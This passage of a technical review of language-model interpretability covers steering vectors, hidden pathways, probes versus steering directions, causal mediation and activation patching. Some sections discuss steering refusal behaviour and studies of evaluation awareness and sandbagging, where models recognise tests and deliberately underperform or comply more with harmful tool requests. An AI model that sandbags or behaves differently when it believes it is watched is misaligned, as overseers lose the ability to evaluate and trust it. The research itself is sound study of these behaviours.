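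The theorem implies that steering a model into a harmful behaviour does not prove that a user could elicit that behaviour with text. But the theorem would hold even for a tiny vector, whose effect some prompt might closely imitate, so it can't distinguish mild steering from extreme steering. The comparison with natural changes is more informative.

The shape of the path along which steering moves the activations can matter as well as its length. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) studied questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" It fitted a curved surface to the model's natural activations and compared steering along that surface with steering in a straight line. Steering in a straight line moved the activations far from their natural values, while steering along the surface produced outputs more like those of an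 unsteered model.

### Hidden pathways

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common interventions push activations away from their natural distribution. This is sometimes harmless, but it can cause problems by activating pathways that are dormant on ordinary inputs.

To test whether researchers can detect such cases, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' normal answers stayed the same. Switching the pathways off after a successful intervention showed whether the success had depended on them. The interventions included steering with a difference of means.

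Distance from natural activations was a poor way to detect interventions that succeeded through a hidden pathway. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", the usual distance measures had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than chance, because these interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than the others. A better method restricted each neuron in later layers to its natural range and measured how much of the decision disappeared. It worked well when a hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their range, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

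Optimised directions were especially prone to this failure. Liu and Chen trained directions to produce the desired answer on the pronoun task, and 81–100% of the directions' successes relied mainly on the hidden pathways, except in the version that kept every neuron within its natural range. A steering vector trained to maximise a behaviour may carry a similar risk.

In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one test of subject–verb agreement, where the search had to avoid the directions known to carry the information. Liu and Chen treat these as possible, unconfirmed cases of the wrong mechanism. The low rates elsewhere are reassuring, but the check can miss pathways in which each value is normal on its own.

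### How a refusal vector's effect spreads

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced what happens inside a model after a researcher adds a refusal vector. They studied Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, mainly with difference-of-means vectors. For each response, they compared a steered and an unsteered run on the same text, then used a version of integrated gradients to score every connection from one component's output to another's input.

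A small part of the network carried most of the steering effect. In Gemma, 900 of the 8,790 connections from the steering layer onwards were enough to preserve 85% of the effect on the logit difference when all the others kept their unsteered values. In Llama, 11% of the connections were enough, and in Qwen, 8%. The remaining connections had almost no effect by themselves. Vectors trained by other methods acted through largely the same connections, even though they pointed in fairly different directions.

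Cheng and colleagues tested what the steering vector changes in attention by freezing either the attention weights or the value vectors at their unsteered values. In separate tests, they removed only the steering vector's direct input to the values or MLPs. The table shows how much steering success changed, averaged over the three models and both steering directions.

| Part of the steering effect removed | Average loss |
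|---|---|
| All changes to attention weights | 8.83% |
| All changes to attention values | 64% |
| Direct input to attention values | 47% |
| Direct input to MLPs | 45% |

The losses don't add up to 100% because the routes interact. For example, changes to the values in one layer also affect the MLPs in later layers.

The refusal vector therefore works mostly by changing the information attention heads move, and hardly at all by changing which tokens they read from. This is partly because the experiment adds the same vector at every token. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so it picks up the same total amount of the vector wherever it attends, apart from the effects of normalisation. If the vector were added at only one token, the attention weights could matter much more.

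This result somewhat supports attribution methods that freeze attention weights, at least for this kind of intervention. But the steered and unsteered runs use the same prompt, so the connections show how an added vector spreads rather than how a harmful request normally leads to refusal. Cheng and colleagues also tested only one behaviour and one steering layer per model.

### Comparing the vector with other directions

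A steering claim needs a comparison with natural changes in activations, with random and related directions of equal length, and with the vector's effects on other behaviours. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports the length of the added vector relative to the average activation length. This ratio is useful for comparing layers and models, but Shih and colleagues use a stricter comparison, with the natural difference between two prompts. Similar prompts share most of their activation, so a vector can be short relative to the activation but still much longer than the natural difference.

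Random directions of the same length as the vector test whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. Random directions can also change behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one changed the measured behaviour by about 7 to 8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that some larger Qwen models drifted towards English under random perturbations, although the language vector usually had a much stronger effect. Comparing a steered model only with an unsteered one would attribute some of this general sensitivity to the vector.

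In the two-number model, about 35% of random vectors of the same length as v raise y by more than v does, so this control would show that v is not special. The control is much weaker in a large model. If the state had 4,096 entries and y still depended only on the first, a typical random vector of that length would change y by about 0.07, compared with 2 for v. v would then look highly specific, even though most of its length was along an entry that has no effect on y.

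Related directions are a harder test. Shih and colleagues compared the function vectors with several others of equal length:

| Direction | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the task | 54% | 82% |
| Difference between this prompt's two activations | 61% | −10% |
| Average of such differences | 61% | 9% |
| Function vector for another task | 67% | −3% |
| Random direction | 18% | −32% |

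In Llama, only the function vector for the task had a large positive effect, but in Qwen, the function vector for a different task worked at least as well as the task's own. Comparing the Qwen vector only with a random direction would have made it seem specific to its task.

Another way to make a related direction is to swap the positive and negative labels in randomly chosen pairs of the contrast set, then recompute the vector. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) used this control in *SteerCheck* for an anti-sycophancy vector in Qwen3-14B. They scaled each direction to change the next-token probabilities on neutral prompts by the same amount, instead of giving all directions the same length. The real vector changed the gap between two answers' logits by 4.23. The 95th percentile was 2.35 for random directions and 4.12 for shuffled ones, and 4 of the 320 shuffled directions changed the gap more than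 the real vector did.

Those four had cosines of at least 0.80 with the real vector, and about a quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with it. Shuffling doesn't remove a direction that all the pairs share. If every pair has the difference (1, 0), changing the signs can only give a positive, negative or zero multiple of (1, 0). Luo and colleagues recommend reporting these cosines with the result, because a shuffled direction may work well simply by resembling the vector under test.

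The average effect of such controls can also mislead. Random and shuffled directions are as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so their effects would tend to cancel even if each were strong. Raj tested 109 steering settings in four models and found that the real vector raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points, while the controls averaged close to zero. The spread of the control effects is more informative: the real vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the random directions in 96% of settings, but exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the shuffled directions in only 72.5%.

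### Effects on other behaviours

A vector that changes the intended behaviour may also change many others. In one set of experiments, Raj chose steering strengths meant to keep losses on three general benchmarks within 3 percentage points. Accuracy on a separate set of maths problems still fell by about 10 points on average, although most individual losses were statistically uncertain. The models also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, especially at higher strengths.

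If a vector represents hallucination, subtracting it should make hallucination less common. In Raj's multiple-choice tests, adding and subtracting the vector generally had opposite effects. But when the models wrote free text, adding and subtracting it both raised the average hallucination rating, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. Some of this increase could come from general disruption, which would make the models less accurate in either case.

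Steering can have side effects because the model has learned to link two behaviours, even if the vector is not impure. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about fictional characters, each with two unrelated behaviours. One character, Ducky, explained science like a playful rubber duck and discouraged people from having human friends. After this training alone, the model showed little or no sign of either behaviour. But steering it towards the rubber-duck style also made it discourage friendships, in up to 70% of responses. The same kind of steering never had this effect in a model that had not been trained on the documents.

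Hahm and colleagues suspected that the vectors for the two behaviours might overlap, so they removed the component along the friendship vector from the rubber-duck vector. Steering with the resulting vector still made the model discourage friendships in up to 60% of responses, though only at some of the many layers and strengths tested. This shows that a vector can bring out a second behaviour even when it has no component along that behaviour's vector, because later layers can link the two.

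## Does the direction that detects a behaviour also control it?

To read an alignment score as responsibility, we have to assume that the direction that detects a behaviour also controls it. Researchers test this by detecting a behaviour and steering the model towards it with the same direction, or at least with directions found by the same method. They find that success at detection is a poor guide to success at steering.

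### Equal detectors with unequal effects

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran an early large comparison of detection and steering methods on two Gemma 2 models. For each of 500 concepts, they generated 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without, and computed directions by several methods. They measured detection by AUROC. For steering, a judge model rated the steered model's text for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. Failure on any of the three sharply lowered the combined score, which ranged from 0 to 2.

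| Direction | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with a matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |

The difference of means and the linear probe detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well. Choosing SAE latents by how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. The direction trained for both tasks came closest to doing both well, though asking for the concept in the prompt scored higher, at 0.894.

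### Three safety-relevant behaviours in one model

Many of those 500 concepts concern particular words, so the results may not carry over to behaviours such as deception. Bajwa and Poesio made a similar comparison for deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They built five detectors for each behaviour: difference of means and logistic regression, each applied to the last token and to an average over tokens, plus a logistic regression that learns how much weight to give each token. They steered with all but the two last-token versions. A steering strength of 1 moved the activations by the average gap between the two classes, which makes strengths comparable across vectors.

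The researchers measured the effect of steering in two ways. In the first, called the readout, they steered the model's activations on a transcript that lacks the behaviour, then asked the model whether the behaviour was present. The score is the change in P(Yes) − P(No) divided by the normal difference between transcripts with and without the behaviour, so a score of 1 means that steering produced the full difference. In the second, the model wrote its own reply under steering, and a judge model rated the behaviour from 1 to 10.

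| Behaviour | Best detector on unfamiliar data | AUROC | Best steering vector by the readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Logistic regression, averaged | 0.722 | Difference of means, averaged |
| High stakes | Logistic regression, averaged | 0.774 | Difference of means, averaged |
| Sycophancy | Difference of means, last token | 0.879 | Logistic regression, learned weights |

For deception and high stakes, logistic regression detected best and the difference of means steered best. On unfamiliar high-stakes conversations, the difference of means moved the readout by 1.34 at strength 2, compared with 0.32 for averaged logistic regression. On one of the deception test sets, averaged logistic regression detected deception with an AUROC above 0.95, yet steering towards deception with the same method made the model slightly less likely to call a transcript deceptive.

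The pattern reversed for sycophancy, which Bajwa and Poesio attribute partly to their data. The template replies usually differ only in the final answer, so averaging over tokens weakens the averaged vectors. The learned weights can concentrate on the answer, which received 38% of the total weight in one example. The last-token difference of means detected sycophancy best, but Bajwa and Poesio never steered with it, so it might also have been the best steering vector.

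The reversal also depends on the readout. By the judge's ratings, the difference of means was the only vector that made the model much more sycophantic. At strength 1, it raised the average rating on unfamiliar maths questions from about 1 to 9.42, while the readout moved the wrong way, to −0.92. The replies also became less coherent, so the high rating doesn't show that the vector changes sycophancy alone. For deception and high stakes, the judge's ratings changed little on unfamiliar data even where the readout moved, so changing how a model assesses a transcript evidently doesn't always change how it behaves.

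These experiments compare methods of computing vectors more than individual vectors. For high stakes and sycophancy, Bajwa and Poesio detected at layers 20 and 19 respectively but steered at layers 6 to 10, with a new vector for each layer. An alignment score at layer 20 would therefore use a vector they never steered with.

### Extracting a signal and describing it

A problem from brain imaging explains why a good detector can point in a different direction from the behaviour's effect on the activations. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish a filter, the weights that best extract a signal, from a pattern, the way the signal appears in the measurements. In their simplest example, there are two measurements:

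x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Here s is the signal and d is noise that affects both measurements, such as a heartbeat. The best detector subtracts the second measurement from the first, which leaves exactly s, so its weights are (1, −1). But the signal changes only x₁, so the signal's pattern is (1, 0). The detector needs x₂ to remove the noise, even though x₂ contains no information about the signal.

The irrelevant measurement can even get the larger weight. In a second example, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first measurement differs on average between the classes. Because the noise in the two measurements is correlated, the best weights are proportional to (1, 2).

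Haufe and colleagues recover the pattern by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the measurements. If s and d are independent with variances 1 and 4, the covariance matrix in the first example has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4). Multiplying it by the weights (1, −1) gives the pattern (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0).

This matters for alignment scores because a probe's weights are a filter. In the first example, a component that writes (0, −1) into the activation would raise the probe's output by 1 but write nothing along the signal's pattern. If we used the probe's weights as the behaviour vector, that component would get a positive alignment score for changing a number that the behaviour doesn't affect.

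Whether the pattern or the probe's weights steer better depends on how the model uses the activation. If the model's output is x₁, adding a unit vector along the pattern raises it by 1, while a unit vector along the probe's weights raises it by 0.71. If later layers remove the noise, so that the output is x₁ − x₂, the pattern still raises it by 1 but the probe's weights raise it by 1.41. A pattern can also be misleading. In the two-number model, the difference of means was (1, 2), but the second entry had no effect on the output.

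### From the best probe to the difference of means

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested directions between these two extremes. They used

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻),

scaled to length 1, where Σ is the covariance within the classes and I is the identity matrix. A small λ makes w correct strongly for correlated noise, like the filter in the example. A very large λ makes the correction negligible, so w points along the difference of means. For two classes, Haufe and colleagues' conversion turns the fully corrected filter (λ = 0) into a vector that points exactly along this difference.

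They tried 13 values of λ, plus the difference of means itself, for truthfulness and positive sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. To keep a direction from looking better just because it disturbed the model more, they compared all directions at the same level of side effects, measured by how much steering changed next-token probabilities on unrelated sentences.

In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best when λ was close to the average within-class variance of one activation entry. AUROC was 0.96–0.98 there, compared with 0.60–0.89 at the difference of means. Steering was strongest with λ between 10 and 316 times that variance, much closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best region for detection had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. When the comparison was repeated across layers, the same ordering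 appeared in 59 of 60 combinations.

The gap was smaller for sentiment. The best detector steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between them steered 27–56% better. Part of this advantage arose because the detector and the steering test used different kinds of text. With matched texts, the advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third, though the best detector still differed from the best steering vector.

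For a third concept, whether the model lacks a correct answer to a question, one direction could almost serve for both detection and steering. Steering Qwen with the probe raised abstention on its uncertain wrong answers by 28 percentage points, compared with 30 for the difference of means. In Gemma, both raised abstention by 18 points, while in Llama the probe was weaker, at 32 points against 44. A probe can work as a steering vector, but we can't judge how well it will steer from its AUROC.

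Detection also transferred between models more reliably than steering did. Sadeghi and Becker carried truthfulness and sentiment directions from one model to another using linear maps fitted on neutral text. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. Transferred differences of means had 44–93% of the steering effect of the target's own vectors, and this share was lower than the probes' share in 11 of 12 comparisons. Some of the loss in transfer may come from the maps, which fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text.

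A difference in activations that is easy to detect across tasks may also fail to provide a useful way to control the model across tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) reports an experiment that patched activations from step-by-step solutions into runs where the model had to answer immediately. Each activation was labelled by whether it produced the correct answer. A probe trained to predict this label on one task scored above chance on another in 587 of 600 pairs of tasks.

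To steer the model, they built a direction from the averages of successful and unsuccessful activations, avoiding probe weights for the reason Haufe and colleagues give. They rotated the final activation of the direct prompt to point along this direction. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 46% to 85% with a separate direction for each question, but stayed at 46% with one average direction per task. The separate directions have an unfair advantage because they come from activations that already produced the right answer and may contain it. Rotating the final activation onto a task average also discards information it held about the question. Still, the result shows that a property can be detectable across many questions even when no single direction improves the answers.

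### Recognising a test and acting on it

The difference between detection and control affects safety in the case of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognises a test might sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability. If one direction both revealed this recognition and controlled the sandbagging, researchers could look for the direction and remove it.

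A preliminary experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in June 2026 found a direction that detected a behaviour but did not control it. The direction was the difference between the mean activations for prompts framed as tests and prompts framed as ordinary use, with the same question and format in both. On new framings, it separated the two with an AUROC of about 0.81, compared with about 0.64 for baselines such as random directions and prompt length. Layer 24 performed best on familiar framings, with an AUROC of 0.99, but reached only 0.635 on new framings, so the direction at that layer probably reflected particular phrases in the contrast set.

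The researcher then steered at layer 12 while the model answered questions under a prompt that induced sandbagging. Moving the steering strength from its most negative to its most positive value changed accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. This was below the 5-point threshold set in advance and not clearly better than the results from 24 random directions. Steering at layer 24 changed accuracy by 11.3 points, but the change went the wrong way and was no larger than with random vectors.

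The direction also failed to predict which questions the model would sandbag, with AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.55 across layers. This failure is hard to interpret because the labels were unreliable. One labelling method marked a question as sandbagged if the model answered it correctly under an honest prompt and incorrectly under the sandbagging prompt. Another added noise to the model's weights and checked whether accuracy recovered. The two methods agreed on only 82 of 153 questions.

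An earlier study, *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025), did change behaviour by manipulating test awareness in three 32-billion-parameter models that write out their reasoning. Abdelnabi and Salem trained probes to distinguish passages about whether the user is testing the model from passages that only work on the task. They then edited the models to make remarks about being tested more or less common, and asked them to use a tool for harmful tasks, such as forging a university transcript. The table shows how often the models complied when the request named a real institution.

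| Model | Edited to reduce awareness | Unmodified | Edited to increase awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% |

Increasing awareness made QwQ and the DeepSeek model much more compliant. In Qwen3, reducing awareness had the larger effect, doubling compliance. An activation's strong projection onto a test-awareness direction would therefore not be enough to predict whether awareness makes a model more or less likely to comply.

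Ordinary correlations could also have given the wrong sign. Increasing test awareness raised compliance on the tool tasks, but in the data used to build the probe, QwQ carried out 16.4% of requests in the test-aware class and 38.8% in the unaware class. Abdelnabi and Salem suspect that the requests in the unaware class were less harmful. The two measurements also use different requests, so comparing them doesn't isolate the reason for the discrepancy.

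The 2025 and 2026 results are compatible because the experiments differ in almost every important respect. The 2025 experiment measured harmful compliance in large reasoning models, and the 2026 experiment measured deliberate mistakes in a smaller model. Abdelnabi and Salem's 2025 edits also clearly changed awareness. In QwQ, editing in one direction raised the rate of explicit remarks about being tested from 17.7% to 57.9%, and editing in the other lowered it to 0.8%. The 2026 steering barely changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts, so it may have been too weak to alter awareness. The 2026 prompt also induced sandbagging directly, so the model may not have needed to recognise a test to sandbag.

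The type of intervention matters too. The 2026 experiment added its vector to the activations. Abdelnabi and Salem instead added the probe's weights to the input weights of 800 MLP neurons that were already aligned with the probe, making those neurons respond more strongly to the direction. A filter is a more natural choice for this kind of edit, which changes how neurons respond to activations. However, the compliance figures compare edited models only with unmodified ones, so general disruption may explain some of the changes.

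### A decodable distinction with no effect on choices

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found another gap between detection and control using the realization effect from behavioural economics. People tend to take more risks after an open loss, such as a fall in the price of shares they still hold, than after a settled one. Walsh and Barkett used 756 matched pairs of prompts to compute the difference between Gemma 3 4B's mean activations for open and settled outcomes. This direction separated the two kinds of outcome on new prompts, including prompts written by another model.

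At first, the projection also seemed to predict behaviour. An increase of one standard deviation went with a wager about 84 Swiss francs larger, on a scale from 1 to 1,000. Controlling for features such as the subject and the amount of money involved reduced the difference to 5 francs, which was no longer statistically significant. Within matched pairs, the change in projection correlated at only 0.072 with the change in wager and 0.001 with the change in a separate risk rating. Most of the original association came from differences between the prompts.

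Steering had no clear effect on either measure. The median change was zero at every strength, and pushing in either direction slightly raised the average wager. In a further check, the model classified each outcome as open or settled, and a strong push towards "settled" raised the share of that answer only from 14% to 20%. Some of those prompts accidentally contained the instruction twice, which may have affected the answers. If steering barely changes the model's judgement of whether an outcome is settled, we can't learn much from these results about how that judgement affects risk-taking.

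### Latents that detect one concept and change several

Researchers train SAEs to separate concepts, which might make their latents less vulnerable to this problem. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this with sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. Most latents carried information about only one of the four concepts, but each concept was spread over many latents.

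For each value of a concept, such as past tense or positive sentiment, one study steered with the sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent whose activity correlated with it most strongly, and measured the effects with probes on the model's final layer. Steering usually increased the intended concept but also changed others. The average effect on the target was only 0.25 to 0.84 times the combined effect on all the other concepts, depending on the model and SAE. Some latents were more selective, and the highest ratio was 1.29.

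Mueller and colleagues found almost no interaction between latents, since steering with two at once had nearly the same effect as adding their separate effects. One latent therefore seems able to change several concepts on its own, through the layers that follow. They measured these effects with probes, not in generated text, so the effects on what the model writes could be smaller.

The way the latents were chosen could also contribute. Mueller and colleagues chose them by what they detect, but Arad and colleagues had already found that few latents score highly both for responding to the input and for controlling the output. Even if a latent detects only sentiment, its label may not predict what will change when we adjust it.

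### What a failed steering test can rule out

A failed test rules out less than it seems to. If steering with a sycophancy vector doesn't make a model more sycophantic, the vector may have no role in the behaviour, but there are other possible explanations:

- The vector may be a good filter and a poor steering direction. Sadeghi and Becker would have underestimated control over truthfulness if they had tried only their best probe.
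- The push may be too weak. The 2026 evaluation-awareness experiment stopped well before the model became incoherent.
- The layer or token may be wrong. Bajwa and Poesio found their strongest effects for high stakes about ten layers before the best layer for detection, while Walsh and Barkett added their vector only at the final token.
- The measure may miss the change. Abdelnabi and Salem saw no significant difference in compliance when a judge model assessed long answers, but found large differences when they counted tool calls.

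Checking whether the intervention worked can rule out some of these explanations. For example, a researcher could first show that steering changes the model's answer to "Is this a test?", then measure whether it changes sandbagging. If the answer changes but sandbagging doesn't, we have better evidence that awareness doesn't drive sandbagging in that setting. If neither changes, the steering probably failed to change awareness. The researcher still has to measure sandbagging directly, because Bajwa and Poesio's results show that a model's answers about a behaviour can change while the behaviour stays the same.

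Even a careful null result applies only to the vector, layer, tokens, range of strengths and measure tested. It limits how large the effect could be under those conditions, but only as tightly as the margin of error allows. This is weak evidence about the concept in general, because the model may represent it elsewhere or in another form. The result is more relevant to an alignment score, which also uses one vector at one layer. If adding and subtracting natural amounts of that vector both leave the behaviour unchanged, a large score is not good evidence that the direction is responsible for the behaviour. Both tests are needed because a behaviour already at its maximum can't increase, even if it depends on the direction.

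## How much of an input's effect passes through the direction?

Even when a direction can control a behaviour, a particular input may produce the behaviour by another route. For example, a professor's credential may make a model more sycophantic without moving the activation along the sycophancy vector. Causal mediation analysis divides an input's effect among the possible routes. The variable on the route of interest, here the activation's projection on the vector, is called the mediator.

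### Direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) illustrates the idea with a drug that gives some patients headaches. These patients take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The drug's total effect is the change in recovery when patients take it and use aspirin as they normally would.

A direct effect leaves out the aspirin route. Researchers can fix everyone's aspirin at a chosen dose, which gives the controlled direct effect at that dose, or hold each patient's aspirin at the amount that patient would have taken without the drug, which gives the natural direct effect. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. Holding this patient's aspirin at zero, the untreated level, stops the drug from working, so the natural direct effect is zero. But if the researchers give the patient aspirin,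 the drug works, so the controlled direct effect is not zero.

Indirect effects are harder to define because there is no variable on the direct route to hold fixed. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. Any change must then come from the aspirin.

For a language model, let x be a prompt in which the user claims to be a professor, and x′ the same prompt with a student instead. Let M(x) be the mediator's value on x, and Y(x, m) the output when the prompt is x and we set the mediator to m. Then

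total effect = Y(x) − Y(x′)

direct effect = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x′)

indirect effect = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x′)

To measure the indirect effect, we run the student's prompt but give the mediator the value it has on the professor's prompt.

### From patients to prompts

In a medical study, researchers can't observe the same patient both with and without treatment, so they don't know how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken if treated. Confounding is also a problem in observational data. Severely ill patients may take more aspirin and recover more slowly, which would make aspirin look harmful. Researchers have to measure severity, adjust for it and assume they haven't missed another common cause.

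Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought the method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They point out that a researcher can run the same sentence through a trained model under any intervention, which solves the first problem. Setting the mediator's value also removes confounding between the mediator and the output, because an earlier layer that may affect both can't change a value the researcher has set.

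The prompts can still be confounded. If the professor's prompt is also more assertive than the student's, M(x) may reflect the assertiveness as well as the credential, and setting the mediator to M(x) would then transfer both.

Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2 models. For "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they keep the word "nurse", give the neuron the value it has for "man" and measure the change in the ratio.

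Over many such sentences, the total effect in GPT-2 small averaged 112.3. Changing every neuron at once reproduced all of it, but the effects of changing each neuron separately added up to only 4.0. Vig and colleagues conclude that the neurons reinforce one another. Some of the gap probably comes from how the effect is measured. If two neurons each double the ratio, each has a separate effect of 1, but together they quadruple it, for a joint effect of 3. On a logarithmic scale, their effects would add. Attention heads, which Vig and colleagues tested on other sentences, showed much less reinforcement. Their separate effects added up to within about 11% of their joint effect.

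### Two ways to patch

Researchers usually measure these effects with activation patching. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs. The clean run uses a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations. The corrupted run uses "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run. Zhang and Nanda usually report the gain in logit difference as a fraction of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs.

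Researchers can also patch the other way, by putting a corrupted activation into the clean run and measuring how much the output falls. The two experiments give the component different scores if its effect depends on the rest of the network.

Suppose the model computes y = m + b + 2mb, where m is the component's output and b is everything that bypasses the component. Both m and b are 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean prompt.

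| Run | m | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with m from the clean run | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean, with m from the corrupted run | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Patching the clean value of m into the corrupted run raises y from 0 to 1, so by this measure m accounts for a quarter of the total effect of 4. Patching the corrupted value of m into the clean run lowers y from 4 to 1, so by this measure m accounts for three quarters.

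Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive the general relationship. Let x be the clean prompt and x′ the corrupted one. Patching clean into corrupted measures the pure indirect effect, Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x′). Changing everything except the component gives the pure direct effect, Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x′). Subtracting both from the total effect leaves the interaction:

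interaction = Y(x) − Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x′)) + Y(x′)

In the example, this is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2, so the total of 4 consists of a pure indirect effect of 1, a pure direct effect of 1 and an interaction of 2. Patching corrupted into clean measures

Y(x) − Y(x, M(x′)) = pure indirect effect + interaction,

which is 3. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this the natural indirect effect.

The names are confusing because Vaidyanathan and colleagues use "pure" for what Pearl calls the natural indirect effect. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines the natural indirect effect with the treatment present but notes that it can also be defined with the treatment absent. The names "pure" and "natural" below follow Vaidyanathan and colleagues.

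The interaction of 2 appears only when m and b change together, so there is no reason to credit it to one rather than the other. Pearl's patient is an extreme case. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, both pure effects are zero and the whole benefit is interaction. When causes are redundant, the interaction is negative. For example, if either m or b alone is enough to raise y from 0 to 1, each has a pure effect of 1, the interaction is −1 and the natural indirect effect is zero.

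### Interactions in GPT-2

Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored attention heads both ways, using exact patching so that errors from gradient approximations couldn't affect the comparison. On subject-verb agreement, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 medium, the correlation was only 0.15. In that task, the model might read "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave some milk to" and have to supply the next name. The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

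The 0.996 apparently comes from GPT-2 small, so some of this difference may be due to the model. The choice of corrupted prompt also matters. On the names task in GPT-2 small, the rankings correlated at 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but at 0.509 when it used a sentence in which no name was repeated.

A head's score can change a lot depending on which indirect effect is measured. In GPT-2 small, L9H9 (layer 9, head 9) is a Name Mover head, which copies the remaining name to the output. Its pure indirect effect on the logit difference is 2.575, the highest of all 144 heads. Its interaction is −2.281, so its natural indirect effect is only 0.294, the 12th highest. The head can have a large effect by itself, but damaging it in an otherwise clean run changes the logit difference little.

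Some heads that detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern, with pure indirect effects close to zero and almost all of their contribution coming through interaction. Their output helps only if later heads are in a state to use it. Patching clean activations into the corrupted run would miss most of these heads, while patching corrupted activations into the clean run ranked all nine among the top 26.

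Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe L9H9's pattern as backup compensation, because other heads appear to make up for its loss. But a negative interaction does not show which heads are the backups. Of the four backup heads that earlier research had identified as behaving like Name Movers, three had about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers were disabled. A different head, L10H2, did act as a backup. Its natural indirect effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the researchers disabled the Name Movers. L11H2 went from harming the answer (−0.36) to helping it (0.24).

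These dependencies can make the effect of a large group smaller than the effect of part of it. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads known to perform the task with corrupted ones lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the 26 are working, but push towards the wrong name when the outputs of the 26 are corrupted.

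Scores for single heads can't predict such results, because each pair or larger group of heads may have its own interaction. There are 10,296 pairs among 144 heads, so an exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical.

### What single-site patching can't distinguish

Patching a component in both directions measures its interaction with everything else that differs between the two prompts. It doesn't show whether the component's effect would stay the same if one particular earlier component changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) explain in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* why experiments that patch one site at a time usually can't determine this.

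Suppose head A feeds head B, so that normally b = a, and both are 0 in the unpatched run. Here are two possible rules for the output:

y = a + b

y = a + b + 2a(b − a)

If we patch A, B recomputes and b equals a, so the extra term is zero. If we patch B, the extra term is also zero because a stays at 0. The two rules therefore agree whenever we patch only one head. But if we set a to 1 and hold b at 0, the first rule gives 1 and the second gives −1.

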